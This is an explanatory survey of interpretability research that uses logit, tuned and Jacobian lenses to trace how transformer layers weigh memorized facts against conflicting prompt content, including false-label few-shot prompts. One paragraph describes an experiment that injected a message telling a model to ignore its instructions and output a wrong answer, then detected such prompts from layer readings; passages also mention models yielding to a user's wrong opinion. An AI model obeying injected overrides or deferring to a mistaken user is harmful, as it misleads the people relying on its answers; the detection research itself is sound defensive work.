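# Layer-by-layer trajectories of memorized and in-context answers inside language models

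## Memorized answers, in-context answers and the layers between

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Usually the weights and the prompt support the same continuation. To see how a model combines them, researchers write prompts in which the two conflict, then trace the conflict through the model's layers to the output.

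A conflict prompt is one whose content supports a different answer from the one the model memorized. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built such prompts on a single pattern, for example "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by ___". Apple is the memorized, or prior-consistent, answer because it agrees with what the model learned in training. Google is the in-context, or premise-consistent, answer because it follows from what the prompt states. To check that a memorized answer existed, Ortu and colleagues kept only the facts that the model completed correctly when the false sentence was absent. If a model had never linked the iPhone with Apple, it would have no memorized answer for this prompt to contradict.

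Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls what the weights hold "parametric knowledge" and a clash between it and the prompt a "context-memory conflict". *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this from inter-context conflict, where two passages in the prompt contradict each other, and from intra-memory conflict, where a model gives different answers to different phrasings of one question. Intra-memory conflict can still affect results on a conflict prompt, because a model with several competing versions of a fact has no single memorized answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) therefore separates how often a fact appeared in training from how consistently it appeared. For example, the training text may name a country's prime minister very often but give different names because the government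 has changed.

### Prior against premise, correct against incorrect

Either Apple or Google can be the correct answer, depending on the task. Apple did develop the iPhone, but the word "Redefine" can also be read as an instruction to accept the new statement, which would make Google correct. An answer is prior-consistent or premise-consistent according to where its support comes from, regardless of whether it is correct.

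Suppose a prompt shows several film reviews with their labels swapped, so that every positive review is labeled "negative". A model that continues the pattern gives the premise-consistent answer to the next review, which is marked wrong when scored against the true labels. Now suppose the task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, one of which is false. Here the premise-consistent answer is correct by definition, and a model that relies on its knowledge of the world instead can answer incorrectly.

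When the prompt conflicts with what a model has memorized, the correct answer can depend on how the question is worded. In an example from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a prompt names David Nutter as the director of a film that the model learned to credit to Gus Trikonis. Nutter is correct if the question begins "Based on this document", and Trikonis is correct if it begins "Based on your own knowledge". The memorized answer may also be out of date, which is a main reason for giving models retrieved documents. *Task Matters* (2025) accordingly warns against always following the prompt or always trusting memory, and Augenstein lists when the prompt should override memory among the questions that researchers have neglected.

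| Prompt | Prior-consistent answer | Premise-consistent answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence about who developed the iPhone | Apple | Google | Apple as a fact; Google if "Redefine" is an instruction |
| Film reviews with swapped labels, then a new glowing review | "positive" | "negative" | "positive" |
| Retrieved document that reports a change of prime minister | the former one | the new one | the new one, if the document is accurate |
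| A user's mistaken opinion, then a factual question | the fact | the user's opinion | the fact |
| Valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion: does it follow? | "no" | "yes" | "yes" |

The rate at which a model follows its prompt therefore does not measure accuracy, because a high rate means many errors in the second row and few in the last.

### How a transformer builds its next-token prediction

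These models are transformers, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which one version of Llama 3.1 splits into four tokens. Researchers who study conflict prompts prefer one-token answers, because a single prediction then determines which answer the model gives.

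Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early model that interpretability researchers still use because it is easy to work with, the list has 768 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (12 of them in GPT-2 small), and every layer adds something to it. This running vector, one for each token position, is the residual stream. A layer adds to it by means of two kinds of component:

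- An attention head moves information between positions. At a given position it assigns a weight to that position and to each earlier one, mixes their vectors in those proportions, passes the mixture through learned matrices and adds the result to the stream. It has no access to later positions.
- An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a common reading of this step as a memory lookup: the first matrix detects patterns in the stream, and each detected pattern adds a stored vector in proportion to the strength of the match.

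If $x^{l}$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the summed output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ the output of its MLP block, then

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Applying this equation repeatedly makes the stream at any depth equal to the initial token vector plus everything the components have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from the same equation that the residual stream is the only channel through which a component can affect later layers or other positions. The equation has no step that deletes anything from the stream. A late layer can reduce the support for Apple by adding a vector that points in the opposite direction, or by adding so much else that Apple's share shrinks when the model rescales the vector before its final step.

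That final step is a multiplication by the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of logits, one unnormalized score per token. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the scores become probabilities adding up to one. Ferrando and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no meaning on its own. What counts is the difference between two of them:

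$$\frac{P(\text{Google})}{P(\text{Apple})} = e^{\,z_{\text{Google}} - z_{\text{Apple}}},$$

where $z$ stands for a token's logit. A lead of 2 makes Google about 7.4 times as probable as Apple, whatever the rest of the vocabulary is doing. And since the output matrix acts on a sum, the logit itself splits into a sum: if one holds the final rescaling fixed, one can work out how much each attention head and each MLP block contributed to the lead.

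In the iPhone prompt, the model predicts the missing word from the residual stream at the last token, the second "by". "Google" appears several tokens earlier, so only attention heads can bring it to that position. "Apple" does not appear in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights. Ortu and colleagues therefore treat the prompt as a competition between two mechanisms, one that copies from the context and one that recalls a fact. The two answers may still share part of the route, since a fact retrieved at the position of "iPhone" also needs an attention head to move it to the last token.

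### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Activations are the intermediate vectors a model computes, and researchers examine them in several ways. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a layer's activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts, to see whether the model's output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt, to test whether that activation affects the output.

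The prompt that supplies the patched activations determines what a patching experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The prompt "The Louvre is in" differs in little but the landmark, so if patching in one of its activations raises the logit of "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show which activations carry information about the prompt's language.

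For the iPhone prompt, a suitable partner is the same text with "Apple" in place of "Google" in its first sentence. One could copy the activation at some layer from the Apple run into the Google run. If the output switches to Apple, that activation was sufficient to cause the switch, but it may not have been necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit in which either of two components can produce the behaviour. Restoring one of them brings the behaviour back, but disrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. An experimenter who ran only the disruption test would conclude that neither component matters.

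A probe gives weaker evidence than an intervention about what the model uses. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows that activations correlate with a property, not that the model's output depends on it. Similarly, finding support for Apple in a middle layer does not show that this support affects the final answer. Interventions also have weaknesses. Setting an activation to zero can put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

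### Belief bias

Psychologists studied conflicts between premises and prior belief long before language models existed. Belief bias is the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows by whether it is believable. Take a syllogism, an argument from two premises to a conclusion, that appears in *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*:

> All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk.

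The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were true. The conclusion is still absurd, because the first premise is false. Someone who calls the argument invalid because whales cannot walk has judged whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) states that judging validity requires logical reasoning about only the premises.

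The usual experiment dates back to 1983 work by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues. It varies validity and believability independently, which yields four types of argument (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*). *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) calls an item congruent when logic and plausibility lead to the same verdict and incongruent when they do not. A reasoner who judged only by plausibility would get every congruent item right, so only incongruent items can expose the bias. The whale argument is incongruent, and so is an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, where the bias leads to the opposite mistake of wrongly accepting the argument.

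An incongruent item is a conflict prompt in the sense used above. The closest match is a task in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). The prompt begins "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offers two completions, that seas are bigger than puddles or that seas are smaller than puddles. One agrees with the world and the other with the premise, much as Apple and Google do. The whale example fits less closely because the possible answers are "valid" and "invalid", and neither is the memorized fact. What the model learned about whales can only influence which answer it picks.

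### The order of the two answers

Theories of belief bias in people disagree about whether belief or logic comes first. Trippas and colleagues describe a "selective scrutiny" account, on which belief acts first, so people accept a believable conclusion uncritically and reason carefully only when the conclusion is unbelievable. On the "misinterpreted necessity" account, people start with the logic, and belief decides only when the premises allow the conclusion but don't force it. Experimenters have to infer this order from people's finished answers. In a transformer, anyone with the weights can print the residual stream after layer 6 of 12. Layers are not moments of thought, but they run in a fixed order, so layer 7 can use what layer 6 added, while layer 6 can't use anything from layer 7.

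The iPhone question can also be studied layer by layer. Decoding methods called lenses turn the residual stream at a middle layer into a score for Apple and a score for Google. Comparing the scores across layers shows which answer gains support first and whether the other overtakes it, and at which layer. Apple might lead through the middle of the model and lose near the end. Google might lead from the moment an attention head copies it into place, or neither might stand out until the last few layers. Bypassing some of the late layers might recover a correct answer that leads midway and then loses, but stopping early cannot recover one that never leads at any layer.

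## Reading an answer from a middle layer and finding where another overtakes it

### The model's last step, applied early

At the end of a transformer, the final normalization and the output matrix turn the residual stream into one logit per token. The same step works on the stream from any earlier layer, because the vector keeps the same length throughout. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. Write $x^{l}$ for the residual stream after layer $l$, as before, $W_U$ for the output matrix, and Norm for the final normalization, which brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The lens then gives

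$$z^{l} = \text{Norm}(x^{l})\,W_U.$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what this formula leaves out. In a model with $L$ layers, the real output logits are

$$z = \text{Norm}\Big(x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a^{k} + m^{k})\Big)\,W_U,$$

where the sum collects everything that the attention heads and MLP blocks add after layer $l$. Setting that sum to zero turns the second formula into the first. A reading at layer 6 of 12 is therefore the output the model would produce if layers 7 to 12 added nothing. At the last layer there is nothing left to add, so the lens and the model agree exactly.

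Logit differences convert to odds the same way at every layer, so a lead of 2 for Google at layer 6 again means odds of about 7.4 to 1. Each answer's probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens. Google and Apple could have probabilities of 74% and 10%, or of 0.74% and 0.1% if unrelated words have nearly all the remaining probability.

A middle layer's vector may not make sense when decoded this way. Nostalgebraist points out that a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer. The rotation would lose no information, but the output matrix would produce gibberish until the end. Two features of ordinary transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a direction keeps its meaning unless some layer changes it. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours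 many small changes over a few big ones.

Belrose and colleagues found evidence of gradual change in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. When they skipped one layer at a time, only skipping the first did serious damage. This is a much milder intervention than the logit lens, which skips all the later layers at once.

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist saw early layers decode to nonsense or to words of roughly the right kind. The middle layers usually decoded to a fair guess, which later layers refined. For example, after the text "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" and the final one was "oregressive".

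In another of the post's examples, more relevant to in-context answers, the text contains the word "plasma" and then repeats the phrase "when people say", so that the obvious next word is "plasma" again. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but at the position where it made the prediction, the word became its top guess only in the last few layers. At the position of the earlier "plasma", the word remained relatively easy to decode at many layers. A trajectory at the last token shows when an answer becomes decodable there, but the model may have stored it elsewhere much earlier.

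The same is true of memorized answers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes how a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts about him, including those related to basketball and Chicago, at the token "Jordan", before it needs any of them. Likewise, in the iPhone prompt, "Apple" could be available at the token "iPhone" even if it doesn't appear in the trajectory at the final "by".

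### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens hardly works on some models. Nostalgebraist later found that it extracts little from GPT-Neo, an open family of models modeled on GPT-3. He tried including the model's last layer in the decoding step, but this only partly solved the problem. Belrose and colleagues found similar failures in BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of these two models, the highest-scoring token was often the one the model had just read. On the iPhone prompt, the lens would then decode the final "by" as "by" and reveal nothing about the two companies.

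A less obvious fault is bias. Belrose and colleagues call a lens unbiased if, averaged over a large body of text, it gives each word the same probability as the model's final layer does. They measured departures from this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

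Here $p(v)$ is the average final probability of word $v$ and $q(v)$ is its average probability under the lens. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens typically underestimated the probability of the words the model predicts by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the paper (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

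Lens bias makes it risky to interpret a trajectory as a model revising its beliefs. Belrose and colleagues argue from probability theory that a rational agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted them. A biased lens produces predictable movement. If the lens assigns "Apple" too low a probability at layer 5 on every prompt, that probability will tend to rise between layer 5 and the output regardless of the prompt. A rise on one conflict prompt is therefore weak evidence that recall has begun.

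The third fault is representational drift, where the model may use different directions for the same information at different depths. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states that the logit lens works only if a concept at a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. To check for drift, Belrose and colleagues computed how the entries of the residual stream vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, and compared these patterns between layers. The farther apart two layers were, the less alike their patterns were. A few entries with extremely high variance, present only at some depths, made the mismatch worse, but the drift remained after the researchers removed them.

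### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues dealt with bias and drift by adding two corrections to the logit lens. The first replaces the zero in the formula with a learned constant $b_l$, to account for what the later layers add on average. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, such as one that makes common words more likely, dropping them removes that vector and makes the decoded logits wrong in the same way each time.

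Drift calls for a matrix, $A_l$, which converts the directions used at layer $l$ into those the final step expects. Putting the two together gives the tuned lens:

$$z^{l}_{\text{tuned}} = \text{Norm}(A_l x^{l} + b_l)\,W_U.$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ for each layer to minimize the KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the distribution decoded at that layer, averaged over ordinary text. The target is the model's own prediction, even where the text continues differently. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for learning facts the model lacks, as training a probe on correct answers can.

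Training takes little compute. In GPT-2 small, $A_l$ contains about 590,000 numbers (768 × 768), while a new output matrix for each layer would need over 38 million. Belrose and colleagues started each matrix at the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and trained for 250 steps on a total of about 65 million tokens. A full set of lenses took less than an hour to train on one eight-GPU machine.

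Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the logit lens across the models they tried and had much less bias. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so they could repeat an earlier study of false demonstrations on those models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Researchers can therefore use the same lens to compare the two models, which rules out differences between lenses as an explanation for differences between the trajectories.

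Like an accurate probe, a lens that predicts well may still decode information the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran two interventions.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" searched the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the tuned lens's output. It then set the activation along each direction to its average value and ran the remaining layers. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none had a large effect on the lens but little on the model.

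The other intervention compared the direction of the changes it caused in the decoded distribution and in the model's final distribution. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten directions most important to the lens and replaced the stream's content along them with content from another text chosen at random. The two changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

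These results suggest that the tuned lens uses information that affects the output, but they show less clearly at which layer the answer forms. Suppose layer 5 represents only "a maker of consumer electronics" and layer 9 turns this into "Apple". A lens that decoded "Apple" at layer 5 could still pass the test, because erasing the layer-5 information would change the lens's prediction and the model's output in similar ways. The results also leave open whether the model knows the information that can be decoded from it.

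A matrix and a constant also cannot fully correct for what later layers do. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that these layers transform the stream nonlinearly. If an attention head writes something that supports the answer only after a later MLP block has processed it, the head's contribution scores low under both the logit lens and the tuned lens.

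### An answer that appears too early

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from a middle layer's hidden state, so it may show an answer before the model's own layers have computed it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt requires the model to arrive at Mars before it can answer "red". On a depth scale from 0 to 100, the tuned lens had "red" as its top token from 38 onward. The logit lens gave unreadable fragments below 58 and then showed Mars and red. The tuned lens was misleading about the order of the two because the final answer crowded out the intermediate one.

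In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing. The lens also adds a constant, the same vector for every prompt, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the decoded distributions became nearly identical to those of the logit lens. The improvement over the logit lens at those depths therefore came from the constant, which can make the average prediction look more like the model's usual output without extracting anything about the iPhone.

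The Anthropic-invited review of Gurnee and colleagues' paper gives an intuitive explanation. A fitted linear map uses what the model is processing now to predict what it will probably represent at the end. If the model is processing something about basketball, the best guess includes associated concepts that later layers have yet to compute. This helps with forecasting the output but is a weakness when identifying the layer where a step in the computation happens.

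On conflict prompts, the error may favor the memorized answer. The lens is trained on ordinary text, where the context rarely contradicts memorized facts, so it can learn that signs of "iPhone" and "company name" in a middle layer tend to precede "Apple" at the output. On the iPhone prompt, it might decode "Apple" from those signs even if the model never retrieved the name. The memorized answer would then appear to lead in the middle layers and lose to "Google" later. This is an inference from how the lens is trained, and none of the six kinds of prompt in Gurnee and colleagues' main comparison sets a false premise against a memorized fact. It is still a reason to trust an early lead for the memorized answer under a tuned lens less than an early lead for the premise-consistent one.

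Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens. They measure how a tiny change in a middle layer's vector would change the final layer's vector at the same and later positions. This relationship is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, and they average it over a thousand short texts to get one matrix $J_l$ per layer:

$$z^{l}_{\text{Jacobian}} = \text{Norm}(J_l x^{l})\,W_U.$$

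If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this reduces to the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate concepts more often than either of the other lenses on all six kinds of prompt. Erasing its directions also disturbed the output about twice as much on the multi-step questions. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's own next token, and it did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Because it also averages over effects on later positions, it is better suited to identifying which concepts are present than which of two answers the model would output next.

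It may also not carry over to every model. In the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the correct answer starts at rank 11,184 and reaches single digits only at the last layer tested, where the logit lens already ranks it first. But the reviewer replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the true Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position, and addresses this difficulty by sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately for each.

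For an ordinary comparison between two next-token answers, it makes sense to run both older lenses. The logit lens can miss an answer that the model already represents in different directions, and the tuned lens can show one that the model has yet to compute. If both lenses show one answer overtaking the other at about the same layer, neither fault is likely to explain the result. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts made no important difference to the results, although this check used only one training run and a sparse selection of layers.

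### What to score

A lens produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Experimenters reduce these logits to one or two numbers, and how they do so affects the layer at which a trajectory appears to turn.

Probability is the easiest number to understand, but it depends on the whole vocabulary. Apple's probability can fall between two layers because "the" has become more likely, even if Apple's probability relative to Google's hasn't changed. In early layers, both probabilities may also be so small that they look like flat lines on a graph.

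Rank can show an answer's movement at those depths. Nostalgebraist used it to show that GPT-2's eventual top guess was often ranked near the top by the middle layers, even where it was not yet first. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which examines language-model agents that yield to a majority, ranks whole entities under both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. It takes the first token of each content word in a name, removes any tokens that two competing names share, and keeps the best rank among the rest. It leaves out the last layer because the two lenses can't differ there. However, ranks have no fixed relation to odds. When many tokens have similar scores, a tiny change in an answer's logit can move it up thousands of places.

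Common words also have an advantage. In the GPT-2 replication, the final step adds a constant to each token's logit, and these constants correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing them at the earliest layer moved the correct answer from rank 43 to rank 910 under the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens.

For two competing one-token answers, the logit difference is usually the best choice. It ignores the rest of the vocabulary and converts directly into odds, and a difference of zero means a tie. A control prompt is still necessary because the difference includes any bias the lens has between the two words, such as a bias toward Google over Apple at some layer regardless of the prompt.

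*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) handles this kind of bias with calibrated accuracy. In a task with two labels, this measures how often the correct label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset, whereas ordinary accuracy measures how often it is above the other label's probability.

Suppose a lens gives "positive" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two positive film reviews, and 0.7 and 0.6 to two negative ones. Ordinary accuracy is 50% because the lens labels all four reviews positive. Calibrated accuracy uses the median, 0.75, as the threshold, which raises accuracy to 100% and shows that the lens does distinguish the positive reviews from the negative ones.

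The method assumes that the dataset contains equal numbers of each label, which Halawi and colleagues arranged. If false demonstrations made every review look more positive by the same amount, calibration would remove the shift, and the calibrated accuracy would not reflect it. Because the threshold comes from the dataset, a high calibrated accuracy at layer 10 does not mean that the model would output the correct label if it stopped there.

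Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used a score for multiple-choice questions on which a user states a wrong opinion. Their Decision Score places an option's logit between the lowest and highest of the four:

$$DS(x) = \frac{z_x - z_{\min}}{z_{\max} - z_{\min} + \epsilon}.$$

The tiny $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The top option scores practically 1 and the bottom option 0. This makes layers easy to plot on a common scale but hides how strong a preference is. In the invented readings below, A is the correct answer and B is the one the user suggests.

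| | Weak preference | Strong preference | Strong preference, lower D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of A, B, C, D | 0.03, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 | 3, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 5, 4, −3 |
| B's lead over A | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| Odds of B against A | 1.02 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Probabilities of A and B among the four | 25%, 25% | 9%, 66% | 9%, 67% |
| Decision Scores of A and B | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 1 |

The first two columns have the same Decision Scores, although the first is close to a four-way tie. In the third, A's score rises by half only because D, an irrelevant option, has dropped. An average Decision Score near the middle of the scale in early layers can therefore come from either small, inconsistent preferences or a strong internal conflict.

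### One conflict prompt, three layers

Even when each layer has a score, "the layer where the answer changes" can refer to different events. An invented example uses a model with eight layers and the iPhone prompt. The control is the same question without the false sentence about Google. Each number is Google's logit minus Apple's, so it is negative when the memorized answer scores higher and positive when the answer in the prompt does.

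| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict prompt | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Control | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 | −6 | −6 |
| Gap between them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 7 | 8 |

The false sentence first has a measurable effect on the difference between Apple and Google at layer 4. Apple is still gaining on Google there on both prompts, but more slowly on the conflict prompt.

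The gap ends at 8 and passes half that value, 4, at layer 6. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the layer where the gap in accuracy between true and false demonstrations first reaches half its final size. The calculation here applies their rule to a logit gap.

Google overtakes Apple at layer 7, the crossover layer, which depends only on the top row. By layer 6, when Apple still had a slight lead, the false sentence had already produced 4.8 of its final 8 points of effect. The control shows this, because without the false sentence Apple's lead would have grown to 5 by that layer. From the conflict prompt alone, it could seem that the false sentence had no effect until layer 7.

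The crossover layer is also more sensitive to bias. Suppose the lens adds 0.5 in Google's favour on both prompts at every layer before the last. The top row becomes 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, 0, 0.3, 1.5, 2, and Google takes its lasting lead at layer 6 instead of 7. The same 0.5 appears in both prompts and cancels, so the gap does not change at any layer and the critical layer remains 6.

The critical layer still cannot show which answer is ahead, so it is not the better measure for every purpose. For example, the false sentence could reduce Apple's final lead from 6 to 2 and produce a valid critical layer, although Google never led. The critical layer also depends on the score used. If the score recorded only which of the two answers was ahead, the conflict prompt and the control would agree through layer 6 and disagree at layer 7, so the half-gap rule would give 7. Logits and uncalibrated accuracy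 can therefore give different critical layers even when they come from the same readings.

Published work also uses the term "critical layer" inconsistently. Wang and colleagues compared questions with and without a user's opinion in Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Their Decision Scores separated at around layers 16 to 19, and they describe layer 19 as a turning point. But they define the critical layer as the one where the KL divergence between the two decoded distributions is greatest, and they place it at layer 32, the model's last. Elsewhere the paper says that the divergence peaks around layer 23. A divergence that keeps growing peaks at the last layer no matter where it began, so comparing layer 32 with a half-gap layer from Halawi and colleagues does not show that user opinions take effect later than false demonstrations.

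Questions about order require both the crossover layer, where one answer passes the other under a given lens, and a comparison with a control, which shows when the premise began to matter. An experiment that reports only one of these leaves open whether the premise acted late, or acted early but against a strong memorized answer.

### Averages and single prompts

The invented example is for one prompt, but most published trajectories are averages over many prompts. An average can cross zero even when few of the individual trajectories do.

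Suppose the difference is −1 on each of ten conflict prompts at layer 6. By layer 8, it is still −1 on eight of them but has risen to 9 on the other two, so the average is (8 × −1 + 2 × 9) / 10 = 1. A graph of the average shows the premise-consistent answer overtaking the memorized one and finishing with odds of 2.7 to 1 in its favour, but the model still gives the memorized answer on eight of the ten prompts. Outliers can also hide a common reversal. If the difference rises to 1 on nine prompts and falls to −19 on the tenth, the average stays at −1.

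Averaging over prompts can also make abrupt switches between two answers look gradual. If ten prompts each jump from −1 to 1 in a single layer, the first at layer 1, the second at layer 2 and so on, their average rises by only 0.2 at each of those layers.

Accuracy avoids the problem of outliers because each prompt counts once. Halawi and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences for every combination of model and dataset, then plotted the proportion correct at each layer. The curve does not show whether the same prompts are correct at different depths. If accuracy falls from 60% at one layer to 50% at the last, the model may have lost ten correct answers in every hundred, or it may have lost thirty and gained twenty. In the second case, stopping at the earlier layer would recover the thirty but lose the twenty.

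A better report gives the share of prompts on which each answer leads at each layer, along with the spread of crossover layers. Prompts on which the two scores never cross have no crossover layer, so they need a separate count. The scores may also cross more than once on the same prompt, especially when both are close to zero in the early layers. The last crossing is then usually the relevant one, because it leads to the answer the model gives.

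Belrose and colleagues used a measure of this kind called prediction depth, the layer after which a model's top answer to a question stops changing. They applied it to Pythia 12B and compared it with how late in training the model had settled on its answer to the same question. Under the tuned lens, questions that the model learned later also tended to have greater prediction depth, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 on the eleven tasks for which they report a comparison. The logit lens gave a weaker correlation on eight of those tasks, and on two the correlation was negative (−0.10 and −0.34). The choice of lens can therefore reverse a conclusion about which questions a model settles in early layers, which is another reason to check both.

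A single trajectory can often reveal an attack on the prompt. Belrose and colleagues added a message to multiple-choice prompts that told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to the scores of the possible answers at every layer, using only prompts without the message, and then tested whether the detectors could flag prompts that contained it. With the tuned lens, detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most tasks. But a method that used the full activations from one middle layer matched or beat the tuned lens on nearly every task, so the activations contain useful information that the answer scores leave out.

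## Few-shot prompts with false labels

A few-shot prompt shows a language model some solved examples, called demonstrations, followed by an unsolved one. Halawi and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when the demonstrations are wrong. They observed that models often classify text well without any demonstrations. A model that has just read forty mislabeled film reviews might therefore still compute the right label for the next one, but output a wrong one. If so, decoding a middle layer should recover the right label.

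False prompts have permuted labels. Two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", swap places, while three or more rotate. For example, a prompt might label every plant or vegetable "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable". The errors are consistent within a prompt, so a model could learn them as a rule.

Halawi and colleagues used 14 text-classification datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, topics, paraphrases and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They tested 11 models with between 410 million and 20 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, each with and without instruction tuning, plus Llama 2 7B and four sizes of Pythia. Prompts had up to 40 demonstrations, or up to 20 for GPT-2 XL, which has a shorter context.

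With 40 demonstrations, permuted labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with true labels. Labels chosen at random lowered it by 15 points, and prompts in which half the labels were correct lowered it by 12.

On datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the permuted label more and more often as the number of demonstrations grew, and after 40 it did so twice as often as at the start. This suggests that the model was imitating the false labels rather than just being confused by them, because a confused model would spread its errors over all the wrong labels.

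### Where true and false prompts separate

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to plot accuracy at each layer. The curves for true and false demonstrations were close together in the early layers, and for a given model they separated at about the same layer on almost every dataset. The critical layer, where the accuracy gap reaches half its final size, fell between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J on all but two datasets. It was layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. The separation therefore came halfway through GPT-J but little more than a quarter of the way through Pythia.

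After the critical layer, accuracy tended to rise with true labels and fall with false ones. Halawi and colleagues use "overthinking" for cases where a middle layer is more accurate than the last. They took the term from research on stopping networks early to save computation. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) later applied it to reasoning models that keep writing after they have reached a correct answer, which is harmful if they then finish with a wrong one. This kind of overthinking extends over many runs through the layers, one for each token, whereas the kind Halawi and colleagues describe happens within a single run.

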